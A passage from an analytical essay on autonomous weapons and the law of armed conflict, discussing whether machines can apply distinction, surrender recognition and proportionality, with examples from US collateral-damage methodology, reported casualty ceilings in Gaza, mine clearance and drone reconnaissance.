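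Other recent work also suggests that a system's accuracy in one setting is weak evidence of its accuracy in another. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tried publicly available models and civilian training data on military vehicles, some small in the image or partly hidden. It concluded that training on images from the military setting is still crucial, but few such images are public. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, found that an existing set of military drone images left out many real-world conditions, and created greyscale, thermal, night-vision and obscured sets to cover some of them. For radar images, the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists what a system should withstand, including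 unfamiliar imaging conditions, partly hidden targets, changes in a target's pose and electronic jamming. A commander would need accuracy figures for the conditions of the actual mission, and armed forces seldom publish such figures from combat.

A decoy does the opposite of camouflage by presenting the profile of a target that isn't there. Stein and colleagues tested only camouflage, so their results do not show how often a decoy would fool a detector. A missile fired at an inflatable tank in an empty field is wasted but harms no civilian. If the tank is beside a house, a weapon that relies on the profile will fire towards the house.

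### A farmer with a rifle and a man digging by a road

Whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on their status, what they are doing and whether they are hors de combat. Status is easiest to recognise in a war between regular armies, whose soldiers wear uniforms. Sparrow suggests that a machine could pick out enemy troops by treating as a soldier anyone whose body-sized heat signature lies within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This is usable as a fixed rule because a machine can measure everything in it.

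Suppose a sentry gun with that rule detects a farmer carrying a rifle across a field during a civil war. The rule flags him, but under the ICRC's guidance his legal position could be any of the following:

- He belongs to an organised armed group, and fighting is his continuous function. He is a lawful target even when he puts down the rifle and picks up a hoe.
- He is a civilian who fights now and then. He is a lawful target only during each hostile act, which can include the journey there and back. Once he has hidden the rifle and gone back to his crops, he is protected again.
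- He carries the rifle to keep wild dogs off his sheep, and is protected throughout.

The gun's sensors would return the same data in all three cases. The ICRC calls the occasional fighter's changing status the "revolving door" of civilian protection. It defends the arrangement by arguing that nobody can reliably predict whether a civilian who has fought before will fight again. A machine applying this rule would have to track the farmer over time, because a single observation cannot show whether he is on his way home from an ambush.

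A civilian's protection from attack depends on whether their actions amount to direct participation in hostilities. Under the guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three criteria.

An act meets the threshold of harm if it is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects legally protected from direct attack. A person can meet it without a weapon, for example by clearing the enemy's mines or sending targeting information to an attacking force. Experts consulted by the ICRC discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attackers where they were. A gun programmed to detect firearms would ignore her and flag a shepherd who carries one. The gun's owners lose some military advantage if it ignores her, but flagging the shepherd may kill a civilian.

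Direct causation means that the act brings about the harm in a single step, or is an integral part of a specific operation that does. The ICRC treats assembling a bomb in a workshop as too remote from the explosion to meet this test, though its experts disagreed about whether bomb-making by armed groups could sometimes qualify. A man digging beside a road at night is taking a direct part in hostilities if he is burying a bomb. If he is mending the road, he generally remains protected even if the army drives on it, because road repair outside a particular military operation counts only as part of the general war effort. A classifier could label "person digging beside road" correctly every time and still leave the legal question open, because the label doesn't distinguish burying a bomb from mending the road or clearing a drain.

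The remaining criterion is belligerent nexus, which requires that the act be specifically designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. A farmer who shoots at soldiers while they loot his house does not meet it, because he is defending himself against unlawful violence. Bank robbers who exchange fire with the police during an ordinary robbery do not meet it either. The ICRC wants attackers to consider the objective purpose of an act, not private motives, and to judge that purpose from verifiable facts. But the facts that protect the farmer are who entered his house and what they did there, and this may all have happened before the gun detected him.

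Programmers are unlikely to find a complete list of conditions in the guidance. Whether preparing for an attack counts as participation, for example, depends on factors that "cannot be comprehensively described in abstract terms". The criteria are also disputed. Krebsbach's *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) contrasts the ICRC's view with the approach of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual.

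### Surrender and wounds

A soldier who surrenders may still match every feature in a target profile, so the machine has to recognise what people are doing as well as who they are. It must detect that soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands. Software for recognising body posture has improved a great deal since Sparrow wrote in 2015, but smoke, darkness and distance still interfere with it.

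The signs of surrender also vary. According to Sparrow, the crew of a tank typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and get on top of the vehicle or beside it. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender. Because of this variety, he argues that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. The soldiers intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control. They also intend the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that failing to see it would be unreasonable. A machine with a fixed list of gestures will fail to recognise the surrender of a soldier who makes that intention plain in some other way.

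Enemy troops can also use a listed gesture dishonestly. If a gun always stops for raised hands, they can raise their hands whenever it points at them and start shooting again when it turns away. Feigned surrender is illegal, but a machine may be unable to detect it. If programmers make the gun ignore surrenders from people who have tricked it once, it may later shoot those people when they really surrender. Where no soldiers depend on the gun for protection, a false surrender endangers only equipment, so the safest rule is to accept every apparent surrender, although the enemy could then stop the gun at will.

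A wounded soldier may give no signal. A man lying still in long grass could be unconscious or taking aim, and a heat sensor may not show the difference.

Sparrow discusses several standards of reliability that people might demand of a machine. It could be required to match actual soldiers, including the careless ones, to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check, or to come close to perfection. Someone who cares only about reducing total harm should accept a machine that does as well as actual soldiers, but someone who thinks each surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked will demand at least reasonable effort. Sparrow does not choose between the standards, but he expected even the lowest to remain out of reach for some time.

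In some attacks, the person who launches the weapon can look for signs of surrender instead. Sparrow says a weapon is on a "tight leash" if it chooses among a few targets that people are already watching and strikes soon after launch. He compares such a weapon to a torpedo. If a ship surrenders while the torpedo is in the water, sinking it is a tragedy but not a war crime. An underwater vehicle that hunts warships across a wide area is on a "long leash", and nobody has checked whether the ship it attacks has surrendered.

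Sparrow is undecided whether a low estimated risk of striking a surrendered ship is enough to justify using a weapon on a long leash, or whether each ship's crew is entitled to a separate check that they haven't surrendered. He also asks whether such a weapon conflicts with the ban on ordering that there be no survivors, since its users know that some people will have no chance to surrender to it. A time limit reduces the chance that a target surrenders between the launch and the strike, and it requires no recognition software.

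### Why 99% accuracy may not be enough

Suppose engineers solved most of these problems and built a classifier that was right 99% of the time for both combatants and civilians. If a force used it in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them combatants, it would correctly flag 99 combatants. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the 9,900 civilians, or 99 people, so half of the people it flagged would be civilians.

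Let *p* be the share of combatants in the population, *s* the share of combatants that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of civilians that it flags by mistake. Then:

Share of flagged people who are combatants = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.01, *s* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01, the result is 0.5. The table compares this with other invented cases, each with 100 combatants.

| Case | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
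|---|---|---|---|
| Town with 9,900 civilians, original classifier | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| Same town, stricter threshold (*s* = 0.7, *f* = 0.001) | 70 | about 10 | about 12% |
| Same town, very strict threshold (*s* = 0.4, *f* = 0.0001) | 40 | about 1 | about 2% |
| Area with only 10 civilians, original classifier | 99 | 0.1 on average | about 0.1% |

A stricter threshold requires higher confidence before the software fires, so it flags fewer civilians but misses more combatants. Using the original classifier where there are almost no civilians protects civilians better than either stricter threshold, and the software still finds 99 of the 100 combatants. Where there are no civilians, it could not flag any, but it might still flag soldiers who had surrendered.

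A second check could also help. If an independent classifier with the same accuracy had to agree, the pair would flag about 98 combatants and one civilian in the original town. But this requires the two checks to make different mistakes. If the first check mistakes a hoe for a rifle, a second one with the same camera and software will probably repeat the error.

The share of combatants depends on the place, so a threshold that engineers tested at an army camp could be far too permissive in a market town, or in the camp itself after refugees arrive. Under the ICRC's guidance, an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a lawful target must presume that the person is protected. The ICRC doesn't define doubt numerically. It asks for the certainty that people can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would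 cause. A programmer still has to decide what probability meets that test, though a one-in-two chance that the target is a civilian could hardly do so.

### Sharkey's objection and the replies

Sharkey argues that there is a more basic problem than error rates. A computer can carry out any procedure specified in enough detail, but nobody has a definition of a civilian that a computer could use. He says the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines civilians as people who are not combatants. He adds that robots lack the sensors to tell civilians from combatants and the common sense to make up for the missing definition. He concludes that states should prohibit robots from choosing and killing targets autonomously.

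In 2012 he wrote that sensors might show that something was human but not much else, and image recognition has since gone well beyond that. Programmers can also train a classifier on labelled examples instead of writing a definition. Somebody still has to supply the labels, however, and investigators may never establish whether the man by the road was burying a bomb, even after an attack. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes the worry that such weapons extrapolate from patchy data about what is a lawful target. People also can't read the rules a trained classifier follows as they can read the governor's constraints.

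Another reply accepts that there is no usable definition but denies that a machine needs one. If a machine must not fire when in doubt, it needs only a description of some lawful targets, and that description can leave out all the difficult ones. The description also doesn't have to work perfectly. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Sparrow helped to found, argues that the principle of distinction cannot reasonably require machines to be perfect when humans cannot be. Conroy thinks engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable "in a narrow range of lawful behaviours", and gives a ship's close-in defence gun as an example.

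This reply requires the software to measure its own uncertainty accurately, but a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, especially about something unlike its training data. And if the threshold is strict enough to protect civilians in a crowded town, the weapon may almost never fire at people there. Sharkey's objection is therefore strong against machines that hunt fighters among civilians, but much weaker against those that attack warships or radars.

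Allowing autonomous weapons to target only objects avoids most of the questions about people's status and conduct. John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, proposed that the machines attack the enemy's weapons and not the people using them. Sparrow replies that a shot powerful enough to disable a tank's cannon may also kill the crew. This does not violate distinction if the crew are still fighting, but it is a problem if they have surrendered. Sparrow thinks the most promising policy he considers is to confine the weapons to particular kinds of warfare. Surrender is rarely an issue in air-to-air combat, and at sea its signals are easier for a machine to read. But under this policy, armed forces could not use the weapons in much of the fighting on land.

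Programmers could also make the weapon hold fire until someone shoots. A unit that is firing has clearly not surrendered, and Arkin argues that a machine can take the risk of waiting. Sparrow expects enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon was in range, which they may lawfully do. Stopping their fire would be useful, but the weapon could not attack troops who were moving or taking up positions. Firing also doesn't prove that a person is a lawful target, since the farmer defending his house from looting soldiers is firing too.

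## Weighing civilian harm by rule

A weapon that has correctly identified an enemy tank may still have to hold fire because two civilians are repairing a car beside it. To apply the rule of proportionality, someone has to forecast both the harm to them and the military advantage of the attack, then compare the two. Software can do much of the forecasting of harm, but forecasting the advantage and making the comparison are far harder to turn into conditions that a machine can check.

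### Harm, advantage and "excessive"

Expected civilian harm depends largely on physical facts, such as how far fragments fly, what the nearby walls are made of and how many people are usually indoors at the hour of the attack. A forecast may be wrong, but investigators can later compare it with what happened. But a programmer who wants a single figure for harm must decide how many wrecked houses count as much as one death, or leave the houses out.

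Military advantage depends on the course of the war. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) compares two attacks on the same command post, each expected to kill five civilians. The one early in the war brings a greater advantage than the one made when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is also worth more than destroying one far from the front. A camera over the command post would show the same building in both attacks. Lawyers also disagree about what counts as an advantage. Some commentators include the safety of the attacker's own forces, though Schmitt and Thurnher do not. If the weapon's survival counted, a commander could weigh the loss of an expensive robot against bystanders' lives.

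The law has no accepted definition of "excessive", and the test does not depend on whether an attack kills more civilians than combatants. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the only quantitative statement anyone can make is that a greater anticipated advantage justifies more harm. Lawyers have not agreed on the most harm the law allows for any given attack. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, concluded that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional. Arkin's program did not have to, because its designers had already entered the acceptable damage for each level of military necessity.

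### How the US military estimates collateral damage

Armed forces already estimate civilian harm by a fixed procedure. A detailed public account is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the Pentagon has since replaced with a classified edition. Under the 2015 version, analysts worked through these steps:

1. They confirmed that someone had positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack on it. If not, the process stopped.
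2. They drew a hazard area around the target, using a radius that combined the reach of the weapon's effects with its likely error. The first radius was large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory.
3. They looked for homes, schools and other protected objects inside the area. If there were none, the estimate was "low" and the analysis ended.
4. Otherwise they repeated the check with radii for more specific weapons and methods of attack. At the fourth level, for example, a guided bomb had to explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls would absorb the fragments.
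5. If protected objects still lay inside the area, or if the target also served civilians, they estimated the number of casualties.
6. They compared this number with the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" in the rules of engagement. If it was higher, the strike went to a more senior level for review, unless orders had delegated the decision.

Someone slightly outside the hazard area could still be in considerable danger, because the accepted risk at the first three levels was a chance of serious wounds just below 10% for an unprotected person standing in the open.

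For each building, the casualty estimate was a multiplication:

Estimated casualties = floor area × share of the building affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

If a quarter of a 1,500-square-foot house is affected, the affected area is 375 square feet. If the table for that region listed a nighttime density of eight people per 1,000 square feet, that area would hold three people. The casualty factor was either 1 or 0.25, depending on such things as how the bomb exploded and how near the building was, so the estimate would be 3 or 0.75 casualties. With a daytime density of two people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate would fall to 0.75 or about 0.2. (Both densities are invented.)

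The instruction called its estimates "perishable" and warned against presenting them as a precise count. They left out passers-by whose presence nobody could predict, weapon malfunctions, and secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition. The instruction noted that most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentified targets, in which case a correct calculation would still have relied on a false assumption. It did not require the procedure for direct-fire weapons such as heavy machine guns, so a force could have used an ordinary sentry gun without an estimate.

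Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that engineers could program a weapon to do this kind of calculation. But the calculation gives the same figure whether the target is a missile launcher about to fire or a lorry full of spare tyres. The instruction left the commander to decide whether the harm was excessive, and the cutoff only determined how senior that commander had to be. CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine centre, similarly describes the French method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

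### Letting people do the weighing beforehand

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that people can judge proportionality in advance so that the machine does not have to. A commander could decide that destroying an enemy tank generally justifies up to X civilian casualties. The weapon would then only have to estimate the casualties and compare them with X. Choosing X is subjective, but so is every judgement of proportionality. X only has to be reasonable, because the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment".

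Because the value of a target changes, they say X must be either very conservative or adjustable. Their example of a conservative figure is one civilian per tank, which they think would generally be reasonable in high-intensity war. If the fighting died down until a tank no longer justified any civilian deaths, the commander would not use the weapon. An adjustable figure could be set before each launch or changed by radio during the mission. They expect later systems to adjust it themselves, for instance by allowing more harm when attacking a concentration of tanks or a tank heading towards the front.

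The legal core of this argument is strong, because the duty of proportionality falls on people. Sebastian Wuschka had argued that using autonomous weapons must violate the proportionality rule, since machines cannot do the weighing it requires. *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015) agrees that people cannot yet leave this weighing to a machine, but disputes that every use is therefore unlawful. Another Völkerrechtsblog contributor suggested that programmers could score the inputs, for example by giving schools a high value in the damage calculation. The contributor accepted that nobody had found a way to quantify the final weighing, but saw no absolute need for the machine to do it.

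The practical difficulty lies in choosing X. For a fixed ceiling to keep every attack proportionate, it has to satisfy this condition:

X ≤ *m*(*a*) for every level of advantage *a* that the weapon might encounter

The limit on civilian deaths must therefore suit the least valuable target the weapon might attack. Suppose the law would accept three civilian deaths for a tank that is shelling friendly troops, one for a tank in reserve, and none for a tank whose crew have abandoned it. If the weapon cannot tell these tanks apart, the only limit that is safe for all of them is zero. The commander can raise the limit by making sure that the weapon will meet only valuable targets, but then has to predict what it will find. Adjusting the limit in flight reduces the need for prediction but relies on signs that can mislead. A tank driving away from the front may be retreating or circling round to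 attack from the side.

### A bridge after the column has crossed

Suppose an enemy armoured column is driving towards a river and needs a particular bridge to cross it. A commander launches a munition that will take forty minutes to arrive. Its rule allows it to strike the bridge if it estimates that no more than two civilians will die, and she reasonably judges that this many deaths would be proportionate to stopping the column. The column moves faster than she predicted and crosses ten minutes before the munition arrives. When the munition reaches the bridge, a man and his daughter are pushing a handcart across. The munition detects two people, which is within its limit, and strikes.

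The software has followed its rule, but the military advantage that justified two deaths is gone. The bridge may no longer be a military objective if the enemy has no further use for it. A limit of zero would have spared the man and his daughter, but once they had crossed, the munition could still have destroyed a civilian bridge without any military advantage. People chose this target, so the weapon is barely autonomous, but a weapon that could choose among all the bridges on the river would have the same fault at each of them.

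If an observer reports that the column has crossed and the commander can still stop the munition, Article 57 requires her to cancel the attack. If nobody is watching, or nobody can reach the munition, the duty to cancel may never take effect. The legal question is then whether, at launch, it was feasible to post an observer or use a weapon she could recall. It would be odd if a force could avoid the duty by buying weapons it could not recall. Schmitt and Thurnher take a similar approach to verifying targets, saying that a force could not use an autonomous weapon in isolation if outside sensors would measurably improve identification and were militarily feasible to use.

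A shorter mission leaves less time for the facts to change. If the column has a 1% chance of crossing in any given minute, the chance that it has crossed after *t* minutes is 1 − 0.99^*t*. This is about 5% for a five-minute flight, 33% for a forty-minute flight and 70% for a munition that circles for two hours. The facts can also change while an artillery shell is in flight, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. A short flight makes an autonomous weapon more like weapons that commanders already use lawfully, though it does not remove the problem.

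**An expiry time** works if people can predict when the advantage will end. If the column cannot reach the bridge before 5.40, permission to strike could lapse at 5.35. The rule fails if the prediction is wrong, and it doesn't cover unscheduled events, such as a ceasefire or the column's surrender.

**A recall link** lets people act on what they learn after launch. If the munition attacks unless ordered to stop, an enemy who jams the link prevents the commander from calling off the strike. If it attacks only after receiving a final confirmation, the enemy can save the bridge by jamming the link. This second design is safer for civilians, but a person must approve the strike shortly before it happens, so the weapon loses much of its autonomy. Schmitt and Thurnher give jamming and the slowness of human operators as reasons why armed forces will want weapons that work without a link. A recall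 link is therefore likely to be least reliable in the situations where forces most want autonomy.

Engineers could also make the rule account for military advantage by allowing the strike only if the munition's own sensors detect armoured vehicles approaching the bridge. This would fix the example above. It would not help if the column were surrendering, or if the enemy had abandoned the offensive and the bridge no longer mattered. Someone would have to think of each case before launch and add a condition for it.

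### Whether numbers can replace a commander's judgement

Human Rights Watch objected in 2012, in a passage that Schmitt and Thurnher quote, that proportionality "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data". The objection rests on the argument that harm and advantage share no scale. Attackers can count deaths, but they measure advantage by things like ground held, hours gained or guns silenced, and an hour's delay cannot be converted into a number of lives. The law relies instead on the judgement of a reasonable person. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

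Schmitt and Thurnher reply that it is wrong to ask more of machines than of people, who also make hurried decisions in confusing situations. The law requires both to be reasonable, not perfect. Comparison is also possible without a common scale, since courts award money for lost limbs. But a court decides the amount after hearing what happened, whereas a fixed ceiling is set before anyone knows the facts of the attack.

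Commanders also use numbers. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that US commanders considered a target's "non-combatant value" before attacking. A value of zero meant they could hit the target with no chance of killing civilians. So numbers can have a place in lawful targeting, but the US cutoff worked differently from a ceiling in a weapon. Defense Daily reported that strikes expected to exceed the cutoff went to a higher authority. Below it, a commander still had to judge whether even one death would be excessive. When an autonomous weapon applies the same figure, nobody makes that judgment about the particular attack, so the figure becomes permission to kill up to that many people.

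The Pentagon dropped the cutoff from its instruction in 2018 and maintains that its estimation process is rigorous without it. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that such cutoffs were "critical" because they forced officials to discuss what level of civilian casualties was acceptable. Her view is compatible with her organisation's objection to autonomous weapons, since she valued the cutoff because it made people deliberate.

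### Casualty ceilings in Gaza

Reporting on Israel's bombing of Gaza in 2023 and 2024 describes heavy use of numerical ceilings on civilian harm. People approved these strikes, so the strikes are evidence about such ceilings rather than about autonomous weapons.

In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation into the Israeli military's rules for strikes in Gaza. According to *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* (AAP, Country News), it was based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Its central finding was that, immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the military allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in strikes on a wide range of military targets. Officers could, for example, attack rank-and-file militants at home among their relatives and neighbours. A Reuters summary in Dawn adds that the military removed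 a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day.

The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call had reported similar figures in April 2024. Their report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, was about Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected militants. Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative Lavender marked, although it had previously accepted none for low-ranking militants. On several occasions, it authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander.

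Accounts of the human review differ sharply. One source quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) said staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. In Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the software's recommendations afterwards, and Mimran adds that they sometimes reject them. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* reports that the military denied the New York Times's allegations. According to Country News, the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods.

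A ceiling of 20 does not prove that any particular strike was disproportionate, because an important enough target might justify that much harm. But the ceiling reportedly covered targets of very different value, including ordinary fighters. As in the bridge example, but on a much larger scale, the number limited the harm in each attack without requiring that the attack be worth it. A ceiling per strike also does not limit the total, so thirty strikes in a day could put 600 civilians at risk without breaching a limit of 20. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the monitoring group documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Those figures show the scale of the killing but not how many civilian deaths the commanders had expected, which is what the legal test depends on.

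How well a limit on civilian deaths works also depends on the accuracy of the estimate that officers compare with it. NZ Herald reported that Israel's machine-learning software predicts how many civilians an attack might affect, and described this as helping Israel comply with the law. According to Reuters' summary in Nukta, the New York Times investigation found that the military had used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk. If a model predicts 10 deaths when 40 are likely, a strike can exceed a limit of 20 without anyone deciding that it should.

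Schmitt and Thurnher propose a similar division of work, in which software estimates the harm and people set the limit. The main difference is that in this case an officer then decided whether to strike. Replacing the officer with code would stop an individual from exceeding the limit, but it would not have prevented the reported change of policy, which came from the senior commanders who set the limits. Conroy said in 2024 that people in the loop had planned and carried out some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current conflicts, and that the AI had done exactly what they asked.

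## Mine clearance, reconnaissance and other support roles

The legal position of a military machine depends on whether it carries out an attack, supplies information on which an attack is based, or does neither. The Israeli software that marked suspected militants and predicted casualties did not attack anyone, but officers relied on its output when they chose whom to bomb. Other military machines look for mines, watch roads or carry water.

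If a machine uses violence against the adversary, it carries out an attack, and the people responsible for it must meet the tests of distinction, proportionality and precautions. If it only reports what it detects, those tests apply to whoever plans or launches an attack based on the report. If it does neither, the rules on attacks do not apply, but Article 57 of Additional Protocol I still requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, so the users of a driverless supply lorry must take care not to run over civilians.

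Marchant, Allenby and colleagues (2011) point out in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* that the same basic robot may carry a gun, cargo or surveillance equipment. Its autonomy may also be unrelated to the use of force, as when a cargo robot finds its own way to a destination.

### Mine clearance

Landmines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,279 people in 2024, according to Landmine Monitor figures cited in *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026). Civilians made up 90% of the victims whose status was known.

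*Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* (Hewitson and Timtchenko, 2026) describes traditional mine clearance as searching an area, locating a device, identifying it, and then destroying it or making it safe to move. Machines can help with each step. Drones photograph the ground, and software marks likely mines in the images. Other drones carry magnetometers, which detect hidden metal by the change it causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Ukraine's defence ministry is training its deminers to use them, according to Censor.NET's *Demining from air* (2026).

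Remote-controlled machines do some of the digging. The Straits Times' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* describes an operator north of Kyiv who sits in a steel cage and uses a joystick to steer a large digger a few metres away. The digger digs up contaminated soil and breaks it apart in a grinder. A smaller vehicle, the DMR-7, blows soil away with compressed air. According to Adevărul's *Cum folosește Ucraina inteligența artificială pentru a curăța terenurile minate*, the DMR-7 could do in about five minutes what can take 45 with a spade.

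At sea, an underwater vehicle usually searches for mines with sonar, moving back and forth in parallel lines. Software or an operator classifies each echo as mine-like or not, and a camera then confirms what the object is. A disposal vehicle places an explosive charge beside the mine. Navies also sweep for mines by towing equipment that imitates a ship's noise and magnetic field, so that the mines explode where there is no ship.

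**Demining and breaching.** A humanitarian team clears a whole field so that it can be farmed, and takes as long as it needs. Troops who breach a minefield under fire need a lane a few metres wide within minutes. They may use ploughs and rollers or fire a line of explosives across the mines, and they accept that some mines will remain on either side. Removing mines after a war is not an attack, because it involves no violence against an adversary. A line charge that explodes beside an occupied trench is harder to classify, and a careful commander would apply the rules on attacks to it. Armies want robots for breaching because the engineers who do it are so exposed. Militarnyi's *UGVs and UAVs Instead of Sappers* (2026) reports that the US Army's 20th Engineer Brigade took part in trials of air and ground robots for such work in August 2026.

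The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines and gives each member ten years to destroy all those laid in areas under its jurisdiction or control. A member can ask the others for extensions of up to ten years at a time. Until the mines are gone, it must mark, monitor and fence the areas to keep civilians out. The United States, China and Russia have not joined.

*Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the CCW also covers anti-vehicle mines and booby-traps. The United Nations treaty register entry *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* lists 106 parties. They must clear or safely maintain the minefields under their control "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities". A party that has lost control of ground it mined must share its minefield records and offer technical help. The protocol also bans mines designed to explode when someone passes an ordinary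 detector over them. It does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea, but Hague Convention VIII of 1907 requires states, once a war ends, to do their utmost to remove the naval mines they have laid. Under these treaties, states may choose their methods, including robots, but remain responsible for the result.

Fixed rules suit mine clearance because the machine has to recognise objects and does not have to interpret anyone's conduct, such as whether a person is surrendering or has gone back to farming. The treaties already call for marked and fenced areas, which give the machine a boundary. It can also stop whenever a person crosses that boundary, and stopping does not affect the outcome of a battle. These advantages are much weaker during a breach, when stopping may leave vehicles under fire in the middle of the minefield.

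Demining also reverses which kind of error is more dangerous. A weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter can kill him. In demining, a false alarm usually means that somebody digs up a tin can, while a missed mine can kill, so engineers should set the software to report anything that might be a mine. A weapon should hold fire unless the identification is nearly certain. The dangerous decision in demining is to declare land safe, and a fixed rule can prevent software from making it alone, for instance by requiring a second search with another kind of sensor.

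Present detection rates make such a rule necessary. Lekhak and colleagues tested 35 versions of detection software on photographs of realistic copies of two small anti-personnel mines, the PFM-1 and the PMA-2. They trained the software on pictures from Italy, then tested it on similar pictures and on unfamiliar ones from the United States. The best detector on the unfamiliar pictures found 67.5% of the mines. A different detector scored highest on the Italian pictures, so a buyer who relied on that test would have chosen the wrong one. In an earlier study that they cite, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 71.5% when the test pictures were completely new. In Ukraine, the demining charity HALO Trust has reached about 70% accuracy with drone images, according to The Straits Times.

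If a field had 40 visible mines, software that detects 67.5% of them would find 27 and miss 13. It could miss fewer, because a drone may photograph the same mine several times, giving the software more chances to detect it. But these figures cover only mines on the surface. An ordinary camera cannot detect buried mines, and vegetation hides others.

The size of the task also creates pressure to rely on quick surveys. Ukraine's military cleared 1,347 hectares in September 2026, according to *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September* (Mukhina, 2026). About 132,000 square kilometres remain, which would take the military some 800 years at that rate. The work should take far less time than that, because other organisations are also involved and surveys can return land to use without any digging. But if surveyors rely on drone images to decide where digging is unnecessary, a mine that the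 software misses may stay in the ground until a farmer finds it.

A rule that was once safe can also become dangerous. Deminers traditionally moved a device from a distance before approaching it, to see whether it would explode. Hewitson and Timtchenko warn that this test no longer shows the device is safe. New fuses can respond to proximity, magnetic fields or disturbance, or detonate the mine after a programmed delay, and manufacturers can fit them to Cold War mines. A robot programmed to pull on a mine and report it safe if it does not explode would endanger the next person to approach, even if it followed its rule correctly.

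Destroying the mine where it lies avoids that mistake, but the explosion can injure people nearby. A PFM-1 contains about 40 grams of explosive and a TM-62M anti-vehicle mine more than seven kilograms, so choosing a safe distance depends on identifying the mine correctly. If the machine cannot do so, a cautious rule would use the distance for the largest mine likely to be there.

### Reconnaissance

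Filming a road with a drone is not an attack, because it does no violence to anyone. A drone can also help commanders obey Article 57, which requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target. It makes more checks feasible because it can fly low over a position and wait there without risking a crew. Arkin's point that a robot can risk waiting applies at least as well to an unarmed one, which can go closer and look again.

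A drone can also show that someone is out of the fight. Marchant and colleagues recount that during the 1991 Gulf War, several Iraqi soldiers raised makeshift white flags to an unarmed Pioneer drone as it flew towards Faylaka Island, observing shellfire for the battleship USS Wisconsin. The drone could neither accept their surrender nor stop the shelling, so their safety depended on the people who saw its pictures. The law protects anyone whose surrender an attacker should recognise in the circumstances, and an attacker with a live video feed has less excuse for missing one. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) reports that Russian troops have surrendered to ground robots several times in the war in Ukraine.

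An observation error can lead to a mistaken strike when a weapon receives it as fact. Suppose a drone's software labels a trailer of irrigation pipes under a tarpaulin as a howitzer, with 80% confidence. An analyst who watches the footage may notice the tractor and ask for another pass. But if the software sends a munition only the word "howitzer" and a set of coordinates, it leaves out the uncertainty. The munition might then check its own rules about distance and civilian harm, find no violation, and destroy the trailer, even though both machines worked as designed.

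People make this kind of mistake too. On 29 August 2021, American operators followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and mistook its driver's errands for preparations for a bombing. The driver was an aid worker, and their missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Hours of observation did not correct the mistake because the operators interpreted everything they saw to fit what they already believed.

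Fixed rules can help at the point where the drone's report reaches the weapon. A force could require every report to include its image, time and confidence level, make reports expire after a few minutes, and bar any weapon from acting on one until a person has looked at the image. Without that last rule, it makes little sense to call the drone just an observer. The Geneva draft covered linked components as well as weapons, so the drone and the munition would form a single autonomous weapon if nobody made a decision between the detection and the strike.

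### Supplies and the wounded

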